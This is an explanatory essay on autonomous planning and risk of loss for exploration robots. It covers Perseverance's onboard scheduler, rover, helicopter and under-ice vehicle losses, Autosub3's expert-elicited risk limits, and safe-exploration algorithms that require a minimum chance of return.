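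Operators set the minimum charge and can also require a certain charge at the end of the plan, when the next plan takes over. If a projection is wrong, the rover still has fault monitors for battery charge, power and temperature, which work independently of the planner.

A second program carries out the schedule and checks it about once a second. If the rover is idle and the next activity is allowed to start, the program starts it early. If the motors are still too cold or an earlier activity is running long, the program delays the next activity, and if the delay gets too long, it sends that activity back for rescheduling. Early starts and short delays don't need a new schedule. The planner makes a new schedule when an activity ends much earlier or later than expected, fails or has to stop. It also makes one when the rover wakes up and about once an hour while it is awake.

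The wording of a dependency determines how a failure affects the rest of the sol. If an activity requires an earlier one to have finished, it is dropped when the earlier one cannot run. Operators can instead let it go ahead if the earlier activity has finished or is no longer on the schedule. Parjan and Gaines tested this second kind of dependency for driving, so that losing one activity would not cancel all the later ones.

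The planner also schedules sleep and heating. It uses a table of expected temperatures to work out when a motor or instrument must start warming up, and shortens the warm-up if the hardware is warmer than predicted. Two neighbouring activities that use the same heater can share one warm-up. The rover sleeps when nothing is due.

### What the shortcuts save and cost

Perseverance's planner sets each activity's place in the schedule before moving to the next, so it avoids searching through every possible order. Ten activities can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and the rover's main computer runs at 133 megahertz and handles about 90 software tasks. Scheduling takes priority over AutoNav, so a long calculation could delay a drive. Gaines reports that a scheduling cycle took 6 seconds on average in the first year.

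The planner also takes other shortcuts. It handles only a limited number of activities at once, adding more from the list as the rover completes them, and it treats temperatures as constant within 10-minute intervals. Nobody can restart the rover's computer by hand, so it matters that the calculation always ends. Chien (2025) writes in *Trusted AI on Mars* that engineers could prove it does, because each part involves a bounded amount of work.

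Because the planner cannot backtrack, it sometimes leaves out an activity that would have fitted. Suppose a high-priority set of images can start at any time between 12:00 and 15:00, while a lower-priority weather observation can only run from 12:00 to 13:00. Each takes an hour, and they cannot overlap. If the planner schedules the images at 12:00, the weather observation no longer fits. A planner that could backtrack would move the images to 13:00 and fit in both. Operators can look for such conflicts in a simulation on Earth and change the priorities or time windows before they send the plan.

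JPL accepted these losses deliberately. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) state in *Simple Planner on Mars2020* that the planner is not optimal and that its designers focused on reducing the large inefficiencies, leaving some resources unused. The team also considered having the planner predict its own computing time so that it could reschedule more promptly, but Chien reports that the gain was too small to justify the extra software and testing.

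Activities with little flexibility in their timing, such as observations that scientists need at an exact time, still need some of the old margin. If a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the planning software on Earth adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. This gives the hardware time to warm up, but the rover has to wake sooner and heat for longer.

### Energy saved and science gained

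The planner made its first large energy savings when Perseverance failed to collect a rock sample on sols 942 and 947, in October 2023. It shut the rover down after each attempt, which Moffi and colleagues estimate saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge. The team could then try again on the next sol instead of using it to recharge. A master sequence would have kept to its timetable after the same failures, so the two can be compared fairly directly in this case.

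Saving energy allows more science only if the rover can use what it saves. The planner's first release had no optional activities, so the rover could only carry the extra charge over to later sols. Parjan and Gaines report that 20 percent of the savings was wasted in the early months because the battery had reached its upper charge limit. A later release added optional activities, which let the rover use the energy on the same sol.

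Chien informally analysed more than 300 sols from sol 1319 onwards and found that 96 percent of the optional activities ran successfully. They added about 7.7 percent to the number of activities the team had directly requested. Because this compares optional and requested activities in the same plans, easier terrain or better weather is a less likely explanation than it would be for a rise between two periods. But planners using a master sequence would probably have included some of the optional activities, so the real gain was probably smaller than 7.7 percent. The figure also counts a short weather observation the same as a long panorama.

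The 96 percent may mean that the team was still cautious. Nearly everything on the optional list fit, so the rover could probably have done more on some sols with a longer list.

Chien considers avoiding recharge sols more valuable than the optional activities. Collecting a rock sample can take a series of steps over many sols, and each recharge sol delays every later step. During development, JPL's mission planners forecast that the new system would shorten the main mission by about 70 sols. Chien does not report how many recharge sols the system has actually avoided, so the forecast cannot be compared with a measured figure.

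The planner added nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year, according to both Gaines and Moffi et al., and up to 75 metres on a single drive. The total is about six sols of driving at Perseverance's average with AutoNav. On the drive to the place where it would wait while the Sun blocked communication with Earth, the rover went 70 metres farther than predicted, which freed a sol for other work. On other drives, the extra metres may have saved no time if the rover still needed another sol to reach its target.

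Better timing has also improved some of the data. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, gives the best results within a certain temperature range. To make sure it was warm enough, planners using the master sequence heated it for longer than it usually needed, and it often ended up warmer than ideal. The onboard planner can start the heating later or the measurement sooner. This improvement would not show up in a count of activities or watt-hours.

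However, in the first year the team filed five reports on flaws in the planner's software, and the rover lost an activity in two of the incidents. None of the incidents forced the mission back to the master sequence, which it used only during a software update and while communication with Earth was interrupted.

### How much of the gain belongs to the planner

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports, citing a paper, that the planner has raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10 percent. That would be consistent with Chien's 7.7 percent plus the benefit of avoiding some recharge sols. However, productivity could mean activities completed, hours of observation or sols saved, and the percentage depends as much on the baseline as on which of these was measured.

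*The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. The planner is expected to reduce idle time, but that doesn't include sleep, when the rover also does little science. Chien and Gaines helped build the planner, as did several of the people behind the other estimates, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

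The mission relies heavily on the planner. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), a later talk with the same title, reports more than 400 plans covering over 700 sols by December 2025. In that time the rover carried out over 12,000 requested activities, drove over 20 kilometres, collected more than 10 rock cores and revised its schedule an average of 16 times a day. Most of this work would presumably have happened under a master sequence too, as would the collection of the Cheyava Falls sample, which Perseverance took on sol 1215 with the planner in control.

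A simple comparison of the sols before and after October 2023 would credit the planner with the effects of other changes. On 25 August 2023, six weeks earlier, the team had introduced new planning tools on Earth. In 2024 it raised AutoNav's tilt and slip limits, and in August 2025 the rover received the driving software that Maimone and colleagues describe. The terrain also changed, from the crater floor and delta to the steep, sandy rim. Other changes could hide part of the gain. For example, the generator weakens with age, so the rover has less energy each year.

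Engineers can avoid most of these problems by running the same plans under both systems. During testing, they took plans from sols 385 to 410, when Perseverance was driving quickly towards the delta, and simulated them with the planner in control to see how much farther the rover would have gone. Parjan and Gaines describe the method but do not give the distances. If the simulator models the battery and temperatures accurately, any difference must come from the scheduling, because the ground, weather and driving limits are the same in both versions.

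## How much risk of losing the robot is worth taking?

Losing the robot is far worse than wasting an hour, but how much worse depends on the work it could still have done, which might be a single dive or another ten years of driving. The risk worth taking depends on how long the owners need the robot, how soon they could replace it and how much more they learn by going further. Engineers in Southampton turned this judgement into a procedure for vehicles that work under ice. The owner states an acceptable probability of loss before the expedition leaves.

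### Rovers in soft sand

On 26 April 2005, Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple about 30 centimetres tall, where it stayed for five weeks. The rover was driving "blind", without checking for obstacles. Steve Squyres, the mission's principal investigator, explains in *A Mars Rover's Great Escape* that blind driving is fast and seemed appropriate because the rover had crossed so many dunes safely. The drive had no slip check to stop it, so the wheels kept turning and dug more than 10 centimetres into the sand, according to JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005).

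Hazard avoidance would probably not have helped, because a height map shows a ripple's shape but not how soft it is. The rover was not measuring its progress during the drive. NASA's *Slow Progress in Dune (Left Rear Wheel)* (2005) reports that in eight of the escape drives, the rover advanced 26 centimetres while its wheels turned far enough to cover 46 metres. That is a slip of more than 99 percent.

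The team then drove with slip limits. In June 2005 the rover moved only 17.1 centimetres of a planned 25, according to Mars Daily (2005). This 32 percent slip exceeded the limit of 30 percent, and the rover did not make the next movement. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) reports that in October a 45-metre drive ended after 5 metres, with slip at 44.5 percent against a limit of 40, and the team backed the rover onto rock. Nobody can tell whether the October stop was necessary, but the rover lost only 40 metres of progress and a few sols.

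In May 2006 Opportunity sank into sand again. This time the software detected that the rover was making no progress and ended the drive while the rear wheels were only partly buried, according to The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*.

In spring 2009, the Mars rover Spirit's wheels broke through a crust into soft sand hidden from its cameras. One of its six wheels had failed three years earlier, which made escape harder. NASA gave up trying to free the rover in January 2010 and lost contact that March, with Spirit unable to turn its solar panels towards the low winter sun. By then Spirit had worked for six years on a mission planned for 90 Martian days. It had also found nearly pure silica, a sign of ancient hot springs or steam vents, in soil that the failed wheel had scraped open.

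### Ingenuity's last landing

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried to Mars, had to land within narrow limits on vertical and horizontal speed. Its software estimated speed by tracking features on the ground with a downward-looking camera. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), engineers designed this system for flat, pebbly ground, which was enough for the five test flights they had planned.

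On 18 January 2024 the helicopter made its 72nd flight, a short hop among steep sand ripples. It climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, its software could no longer find enough features on the ground to track. The investigators think the helicopter hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways too fast, then tipped, and the sudden movement snapped its rotor blades. Other explanations also fit the data. At a briefing covered by SpaceNews, Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, said the root cause was visually bland terrain, possibly combined with steep slopes.

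Ingenuity had already flown over this kind of ground four weeks earlier, on flight 70. JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024) includes a picture from that flight of smooth, hard-to-track ripples. Perseverance's visual odometry failed for the same reason on Lookout Hill later in 2024, but a rover that loses its position estimate can stop, whereas a helicopter still has to land. By the end of its mission, Ingenuity had flown more than 30 times as far as planned, and Perseverance could continue without it.

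### Losses at depth and under ice

Autosub2 disappeared beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in 2005. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, considers an abort command and a loss of power equally likely causes. In open water, an abort protects the vehicle by bringing it to the surface, where a ship can collect it. Under an ice shelf, which is typically about 180 metres thick even at its seaward edge, the same command would leave the vehicle pressed against the ice.

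The inquiry could not examine the wreck, so it had to estimate where the fault came from. It put the probability at 52 percent for manufacture or assembly, 25 percent for maintenance and 14 percent for design. Strutt also criticised the team for having no formal procedure for assessing technical risk.

Nereus, a deep-diving vehicle operated by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States, reached the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean, in 2009. It failed on 10 May 2014 in ice-free water, about 9,900 metres down in the Kermadec Trench, north-east of New Zealand. Debris at the surface suggested that part of it had imploded. Its designers had made it able to return on its own if its connection to the ship broke, but that could not protect it from a structural failure under roughly 1,000 atmospheres of pressure.

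The University of Gothenburg's vehicle Ran vanished under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica in early 2024. On the last planned mission of the cruise, it failed to surface at the meeting point, and searches with acoustic instruments, a helicopter and drones found nothing. Its owners do not know which protection failed.

Ran made the first measurements beneath Thwaites Glacier in 2019. In 2022 it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres under Dotson in 27 days, and the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica* describes the result as the first detailed maps of a glacier's underside. The 2024 expedition was meant to repeat those surveys and show what had changed, but it completed only one repeat dive before Ran was lost, according to ITGC.

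### How the owner of Autosub3 set a limit

Before 2009, only two autonomous vehicles had attempted missions beneath an ice shelf. Both disappeared, one on its first such mission and the other, Autosub2, on its second. The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, which had built Autosub2, still planned to send its successor, Autosub3, under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica to find out how warm seawater reaches the ice and melts it.

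*Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes how the centre decided whether to deploy the vehicle. The person responsible for the vehicle, here the centre's director, sets an acceptable probability of losing it, based on the costs of buying, operating and replacing it. The lead scientist lists the desired missions, with their distances and ice conditions. Engineers then calculate the probability of loss. If it exceeds the acceptable level, they must reduce the risk or remove missions from the plan.

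The lead scientist asked for either a minimum set of missions, with three 60-kilometre trips beneath the ice shelf, or a full set, which added three longer trips. Sea ice in front of the glacier would make both sets more dangerous.

| Planned missions | Risk the director accepted | Calculated risk, optimistic experts | Calculated risk, pessimistic experts | Open-water run needed to meet the limit |
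|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice | 10% | 26% | 56% | 28 km |
| Minimum set, sea ice | 17% | 40% | 81% | 33 km |
| Full set, no sea ice | 20% | 53% | 86% | 43 km |
| Full set, sea ice | 23% | 64% | 96% | 48 km |

The director accepted a higher total risk of loss for the full set, but the risk per trip is nearly the same. Without sea ice, and ignoring the much safer missions in open water, a 10 percent risk over three trips is about 3.5 percent per trip, and a 20 percent risk over six is about 3.7 percent.

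### From a list of faults to a survival curve

Autosub3 had never been lost, so the engineers estimated the risk of loss from its faults. Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, gave eight experts from outside the centre a list of 63 faults from earlier missions. For each fault, the experts estimated the probability of losing the vehicle if it happened in open water, near a coast, under sea ice or under an ice shelf. The team then averaged the answers, giving more weight to those the experts felt confident about.

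These averages went into a survival curve, which shows the probability that the vehicle is still intact after a given distance. The team adapted the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment. In the medical version, each death lowers the curve by a share that depends on how many patients were still being followed. In the adapted version, a fault counts as a fraction of a death:

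S(r) = product of (1 − Pᵢ / nᵢ) for all faults that occurred before distance r

Here Pᵢ is the experts' probability that fault i would lead to loss, and nᵢ is the number of recorded cases that reached the distance at which the fault occurred. Suppose a fault that the experts rated at 50 percent occurred at 12 kilometres, and 20 cases had reached that distance. The curve would then drop to 1 − 0.5/20, or 0.975, of its previous value.

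For missions under an ice shelf, the optimistic experts' survival curve falls by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 kilometres and by only 2 points in the next 70. A vehicle that has run well for 30 kilometres is therefore much less likely to be lost over the next stretch than one just lowered into the water. As a precaution based on this pattern, the engineers designed an open-water run before each trip under the ice, so that the ship could still recover the vehicle if it failed early. They also redesigned a steering actuator that had flooded and removed its faults from the calculation.

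A monitoring run of 48 kilometres would have cut the calculated risk of the minimum set to about 4 percent. Brito and colleagues rejected this as an unnecessary use of ship time. They accepted the full 10 percent risk that the director permitted and chose 28 kilometres, which was enough to reach that level.

### The collision on mission 431

The expedition found no sea ice when it arrived in January 2009. Autosub3 completed three trips, each going 30 kilometres in under the glacier and back. On the next trip, mission 431, its collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice 55 kilometres from the edge. The collision damaged its nose, but it still reached the meeting point. The same mission had revealed a seabed ridge about 300 metres high, which the shorter trips had not gone far enough to map fully.

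The scientists asked for two more missions to survey the ridge. Three of the centre's own specialists judged that a collision like this would lead to the loss of the vehicle 58 percent of the time, and the team added that figure to the fault history. The new curve put the risk of loss at about 5 percent for each mission and 9 percent across the two. The director approved both missions, and they succeeded after a test dive. In all, the vehicle travelled 510 kilometres beneath the ice shelf.

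The 9 percent may be too low. Brito and Griffiths fitted the history with the curve S(r) = exp(−(r/3055)^0.5716), where r is in kilometres. This curve gives their 9 percent if the vehicle has survived 48 monitored kilometres and continues to a total of 100. But each proposed mission involved about 100 kilometres under the ice in addition to the monitored run, for a total of 148. With that total, the curve gives a risk of about 8 percent per mission and 15 percent for the pair. The 15 percent is still below the 20 percent the director had accepted for the full set, so the decision could well have been the same.

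### How far to trust the percentages

In a later article, *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) acknowledge that such assessments rest on subjective judgement as much as on statistics. The experts disagreed widely. Averaged over all the faults, their estimates of the risk of losing the vehicle under an ice shelf ranged from 7 to 39 percent. For one fault, in which the vehicle headed off in an uncontrolled direction, the estimates ranged from 1 to 90 percent.

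The method of averaging matters when opinions are this far apart. The estimated risk from that fault was 48 percent with an ordinary weighted average, but 24 percent with a logarithmic average, which gives low estimates more influence. Brito and colleagues used the ordinary average, partly because a single expert's estimate of zero would have made the logarithmic average zero.

Some of the disagreement came from misunderstandings. In one case, engineers found a loose rudder before launch and repaired it on deck. Six experts rated the danger below 1 percent, but two imagined that nobody had noticed the problem until the vehicle was at sea. Brito and colleagues proposed asking the experts to reconsider such cases.

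A more serious weakness is that the calculations of how far to monitor the vehicle used only the optimistic curves. For the ice shelf, only two of the eight experts were in the optimistic group, so the calculated 10 percent met the director's limit only if those two were right.

The experts also had to extrapolate, because Autosub3's faults had all occurred in open water. Excluding the actuator's faults assumed that the repair would work, and Brito and Dawson (2020) point out that research had not examined how reliably experts judge the chances that such a fix will succeed. The vehicle's safe return does not show that the experts judged the risk correctly, since even a vehicle with a 50 percent risk of loss comes back half the time.

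The advice to monitor the vehicle first is better supported than the percentages, because faults from poor assembly are likely to show early. The right monitoring distance is still uncertain. An earlier assessment by Griffiths alone called for about half as much monitoring as the panel's answers did.

### A bold campaign and a cautious one

A risk limit does not specify how much data a mission gains by taking that risk. Suppose a bold mission under the ice yields 1 unit of data with a 3 percent risk of losing the vehicle, while a cautious mission nearer the edge of the ice yields 0.5 units with a 1 percent risk. The data count only if the vehicle returns, and the vehicle cannot be replaced.

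If a robot has a chance q of returning from each mission, and each mission it returns from yields an amount of data d, the expected total over N missions is d × (q + q² + … + q^N).

| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of still having the vehicle after 20 missions | 54% | 82% |
| Expected data from 20 planned missions | 14.8 | 9.0 |
| Expected data from 100 planned missions | 30.8 | 31.4 |
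| Expected data with no end date | 32.3 | 49.5 |

Over 20 missions the bold policy is clearly better, although it loses the vehicle almost half the time. Even if its risk has been badly underestimated, it stays ahead over that span until the true risk exceeds about 8 percent per mission. At the estimated risk, the cautious policy overtakes it at 96 missions.

The owners could also switch from one policy to the other. Let V be the data they expect from all later missions if the vehicle returns from this one. The expected total is 0.97 × (1 + V) if this mission is bold and 0.99 × (0.5 + V) if it is cautious, so the bold mission is better as long as V is below 23.75. In a long campaign, the owners should run cautious missions until 44 remain, then switch to bold ones.

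Choosing V is difficult in practice because robots often outlast their plans. By April 2005, Opportunity had long exceeded its planned 90 sols but had covered well under a fifth of the distance it would eventually drive. A team that relied on the planned lifetime would have started taking big risks far too early. The university that operated Ran had hoped to use it on later expeditions, but it disappeared on the last mission of its cruise, when the value of its remaining missions might have seemed close to zero.

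### Replacements and cheap vehicles

Replacing a lost vehicle makes the loss less harmful, but it takes time. Suppose a new vehicle always arrives after a delay long enough for 30 missions. The bold policy then averages 0.51 units of data per possible mission, including those missed while waiting, and the cautious policy averages 0.38. The bold policy stays ahead unless the money for each new vehicle could have bought more than about 16 units of data in some other way.

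Ran's owners could not count on a replacement. University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* reports that insurance money and a large donation from the Voice of the Ocean Foundation will pay for Ran II, which the manufacturer, Kongsberg, should deliver in the winter of 2026/2027. The new vehicle will have better navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies. The owners will still have spent almost three years without Ran or its replacement, and insurance cannot recover the observations Ran would have made in that time.

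If the crew copies the data after every mission, losing the robot strands only one mission's data. In the example, sending all data home during the mission would therefore raise the bold total for 20 missions only from 14.8 to 15.2 units. The gain would be much larger for a vehicle that spends months under the ice before anyone can download its measurements. The stranded data may also include the records that would explain the loss, and without them the next vehicle may go out with the same fault.

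Taking more risk is easier to justify when robots are cheap and a team has several of them. The developers of Seaglider, a small underwater glider, lost eight of the first ten vehicles, some of them in areas with sea ice, but only two of the next twelve. A programme with a single large vehicle would have ended with the first loss. Ingenuity was a relatively cheap test aircraft that used cellphone processors instead of specialised space hardware.

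Having several vehicles gives less protection if they share a weakness. Two vehicles that each face an independent 10 percent risk of loss will both be lost only 1 percent of the time, but a badly made connector used in both could disable both. A cheap vehicle that fails early can also waste an expensive expedition if the icebreaker carries no spare.

### The arguments for and against accepting losses

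Any mission under an ice shelf carries a serious risk of losing the vehicle. Anna Wåhlin, the oceanographer who led Ran's expeditions, accepted that risk in advance. After Ran disappeared, she called the loss "a better end than it gathering dust in a garage". The university says that Ran's most groundbreaking results came from its risky missions under floating glaciers. Autosub3's discovery of the ridge also supports her view, since the shorter and safer trips could not have mapped it.

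But a failed mission also harms researchers who did not stand to gain from it. Ran was one of only three such research vehicles in the world when it was lost, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, and other researchers could no longer use it. The loss also cut short the comparison with 2022, which required Ran to repeat its earlier surveys. If the calculated risks are as uncertain as they were for Autosub3, an owner may accept a 10 percent risk of loss when the actual risk is 30 percent.

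The case for accepting risk is strongest when the danger comes from going somewhere new. It does not cover faulty assembly, which Strutt considered the most likely cause of Autosub2's loss, or driving without a slip check on ground that might be soft. Autosub2 could have collected the same data with a better connector, and Opportunity's slip limits cut only a few drives short.

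## Can a robot explore and still be sure of getting back?

An undamaged robot can still be lost to its mission if it drives somewhere it cannot leave. Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 definition of safety addresses this by requiring a minimum probability of return. In their simulation of Mars, a rover under this constraint learned more about the terrain than one without it. However, a fixed minimum can forbid trips that are worth taking even if the robot never returns. The calculated probability is also only as accurate as the robot's model of the ground.

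### The assumption that a robot can undo every mistake

Many learning algorithms, such as R-MAX, encourage a robot to explore by adding a bonus to actions whose results are still uncertain. Proofs that these algorithms explore efficiently usually assume ergodicity, which means that the robot can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Under this assumption, a wrong turn wastes time, but the robot can always go back.

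This assumption fails when a rover can drive down a slope that is too steep to climb, because it can then never return to the ground above. The proofs no longer apply, and the bonus for exploring unknown ground can lead the rover into a crater as easily as across a plain.

### A minimum chance of return

Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe at level δ if the robot can break off its exploration and still get home with a probability of at least δ. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

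E[ Pr(B | P, πₒ, T, πᵣ) ] ≥ δ, for at least one return policy πᵣ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | One possible version of the terrain, with the chance that each move succeeds |
| E | The average over all versions, weighted by how likely the robot believes each one to be |
| πₒ | The outbound policy, which the robot follows from its home state while exploring |
| T | The recall time, when exploration stops |
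| πᵣ | The return policy, which the robot follows after the recall |
| B | The event that the robot reaches its home state again |
| δ | The safety level, such as 0.9 |

Suppose a map has four cells: home, a ledge, a crater floor and a ramp. The rover can drive between home and the ledge in both directions. From the ledge it can drive down to the floor, but that slope is too steep to climb. The only way back is up the ramp, which leads home. The rover estimates from orbital images that the ramp has an 80 percent chance of being firm. If it is loose, every attempt to climb it will fail.

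Under the outbound policy, the robot drives to the ledge, then down to the floor, where it stays to take measurements. At each step there is a 10 percent chance of a recall.

| Position at recall | Chance of being there | Chance of getting home |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 10% | 100% |
| Ledge | 9% | 100% |
| Floor | 81% | 80% |

The chance of return is 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.81 × 0.80, or about 84 percent. The policy is safe at level 0.8 but not at 0.9.

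The rover can do better if it can see the ramp from the ledge. It looks first and descends only if the ramp is firm, so it reaches the floor 80 percent of the time and always gets home. Moldovan and Abbeel show the same effect on a small grid, where their algorithm rules out a move at first and allows it after observing more of the map.

Replacing all the possible terrains with one average terrain would be simpler but gives the wrong answer. If a ramp is loose, it stays loose however often the rover tries it. On the average terrain, each attempt would have an independent 80 percent chance of success, so a rover that kept trying would be certain to get out.

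The formula also requires a single return policy for all versions of the terrain, because a way back could exist in every version without the rover being able to identify it. If the floor had two ramps, one firm and one loose enough to trap the rover for good, there would be a way home whichever ramp was firm. But a rover that could not tell the ramps apart would have only a 50 percent chance of choosing the right one.

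### Why the exact calculation is too hard

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. With every known algorithm that solves all such problems, the computing time grows extremely fast as the problems get larger. Finding the best safe policy is at least as hard.

The proof translates a standard logic problem, 3SAT, into a problem of getting home. The robot might, for example, have to pass a row of fences, each with three gates. Hidden switches determine which gates are open, and one switch can open a gate in one fence while closing a gate in another. The robot assigns equal probability to every combination of switch settings. To learn whether it has any chance of getting home, it must work out whether some combination opens at least one gate in every fence. With 50 switches, there are about a million billion combinations.

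Real terrain may be far easier than this, but a planner must still account for links between places. A rover that finds loose sand on one slope should become more cautious about similar slopes nearby. Without such links, the rover could learn about a slope only by driving on it.

### What the approximation gives up

To make the problem manageable, Moldovan and Abbeel use a single average terrain but subtract a penalty from the chance of return for every uncertain move. They prove that this penalised chance is never higher than the true one. The algorithm first finds the best return policy from every cell. It then looks for the outbound policy that explores most while keeping the penalised chance of return at or above δ. After each move, it updates its terrain model and repeats both calculations.

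For a move that succeeds with probability p, the penalty in their grid experiments is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. For the ramp, this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The rover needs an average of 1.25 attempts on the average terrain, so the total penalty is 0.4. The calculated chance of getting home from the floor is therefore 60 percent, although the true chance is 80 percent. For the whole policy, the calculated chance is about 68 percent and the true chance is 84 percent.

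The approximation can therefore be stricter than the owner intends. An owner who asks for an 80 percent chance of return would keep the rover out of a crater that meets that requirement. The same problem occurs in one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grids, where the algorithm allows a move with an 80 percent chance of return only if δ is 0.6 or lower. They found that a penalty half as large would have been enough.

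### How long the guarantee lasts

The algorithm is also less strict than the definition because, each time it plans, it treats the rover's current cell as home. A level of 0.98 therefore limits the risk of each new plan, but not of the whole expedition. If every move carried the full 2 percent risk, the chance that the rover could retrace its route to the landing site would fall below half after 35 moves. Most moves probably carry much less risk, since the rover often crosses known ground.

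Small risks add up over a long run. To have an even chance of surviving 15,000 steps, a robot can accept an average risk of only about 0.005 percent per step.

One remedy is to set a risk budget for the whole run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the total risk stays within the budget if the risks allowed at each step add up to no more than the budget. But a budget of 2 percent over 15,000 steps allows very little risk at each step. The method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) also requires a return path. Its experiments used a per-step guarantee because a joint guarantee, which covers all the steps together, makes the robot too conservative.

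### The simulated rover on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested their algorithm on a height map of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. They modelled the rover on Curiosity. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter many places it could not leave.

The rover started with heights measured from orbit, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and refined them with its own cameras. The simulated cameras had a typical error of 10 centimetres at about 100 metres, and the error grew in proportion to distance. The rover could therefore judge many slopes before it reached them. Moldovan and Abbeel measured exploration by the reduction in entropy, which is how uncertain the rover still was about the heights.

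| Safety level | Reduction in entropy after 15,000 steps | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

At level 1.0 the rover could not explore, presumably because its model of the heights always left some chance of an unclimbable step. At 0.98 it learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained rover, which soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average terrain without penalties did as badly as the unconstrained one, even at 0.98.

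The constraint increased exploration because the unconstrained rover wasted most of its 15,000 steps. It took whatever move was expected to yield the most new information, which led it into the crater, where there was soon little left to learn. The constrained rover passed up some information early on but could keep moving for longer. This advantage depends on mission length. The unconstrained rover might have been ahead if the simulation had ended just after it entered the crater.

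The results also show that too much caution limits learning. The rover learned almost five times as much at 0.70 as at 0.98. However, Moldovan and Abbeel give only one result per level on one map, so the result at 0.70 may have been luck. They have stronger evidence that a return constraint helps than for any particular level, because they also ran between 20 and 1,000 trials on random grids of each size, and the constrained explorers uncovered more of the map there too.

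The simulation probably exaggerates the danger of craters. The real Curiosity has driven at tilts of more than 25 degrees, so it could perhaps have left places that trapped the simulated rover. The simulated run was also long, since 15,000 steps of 20 metres could add up to 300 kilometres, more than six times as far as any rover has driven on Mars.

Moldovan and Abbeel measured planning times of a few seconds using commercial optimisation software. Delays that short would hardly matter to a rover that needs about 8 minutes to drive 20 metres, but a flight computer would be far slower. Turchetta and colleagues note that the calculation is demanding even for small maps.

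### One-way trips worth taking

A fixed safety level does not depend on what the robot might find. If the rover must have at least a 95 percent chance of returning, it may not enter a crater where that chance is 90 percent, no matter what is at the bottom.

In June 2004, when Opportunity stood at the rim of Endurance Crater, NASA had to decide whether to send the rover in, although it might never get out. The crater contained older rock layers that could show what the area was like before the salty water whose traces the rover had already found. JPL's *Mars Rovers Continue Unique Exploration of Mars* (2004) reports that NASA decided the likely science outweighed the risk. Edward Weiler, then head of NASA's science programme, said the agency had also considered what the rover would miss outside if it spent the rest of its mission in the crater.

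A short visit to the crater is worth making when the expected findings inside exceed (1 − p) × V, where p is the chance of getting out and V is the value of the work still to do outside. With a 90 percent chance of return and 50 units of work outside, the expected findings must exceed 5 units. The owner could apply this rule within Moldovan and Abbeel's framework by lowering δ for a particular trip.

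The team also worked to raise p. Engineers built a surface like the crater's slope, tilted it to 25 degrees and drove a test rover up it. The planned entry route sloped less than 20 degrees, according to a second JPL release issued four days later under the same title. The nearest target was only 5 to 7 metres from the rim. The planners kept the rover on rock and gave the crater bottom a lower priority because reaching it meant driving on sand.

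Opportunity left the crater in December 2004, after just over six months. JPL's *Farewell Glance at 'Endurance'* (2004) reports that the rover had examined the tallest stack of bedrock layers that any mission had seen up close on another planet. The rover did most of its driving after that, so V was much larger than the team could have known, and the crater would have had to offer more to justify the same risk.

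In 2007 NASA sent the rover Opportunity into Victoria Crater, which is about five times as wide as Endurance Crater, which it had explored earlier. Steve Squyres, the principal investigator, still had targets on the plains that he wanted to visit, but he accepted that the rover might be lost. "If Opportunity becomes trapped there, it will be worth the knowledge gained," he said in JPL's *NASA Mars Rover Ready for Descent Into Crater*.

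### Routes that close

After a robot sets out, it may become unable to get back. While the Mars rover Opportunity was inside Victoria crater, engineers saw a spike in the electric current to its left front wheel, similar to one seen when a wheel on Spirit failed in 2006. Bill Nelson, a mission manager, said in *Mars Rover Begins Climb Out of Vast Crater* that with only five working wheels the rover "probably would never get out". The engineers therefore had it leave while all six still worked.

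The slope had not changed, so a map alone could not have shown that the route might become impassable. A planner would need to include the number of working wheels in the rover's state and account for the chance of one failing.

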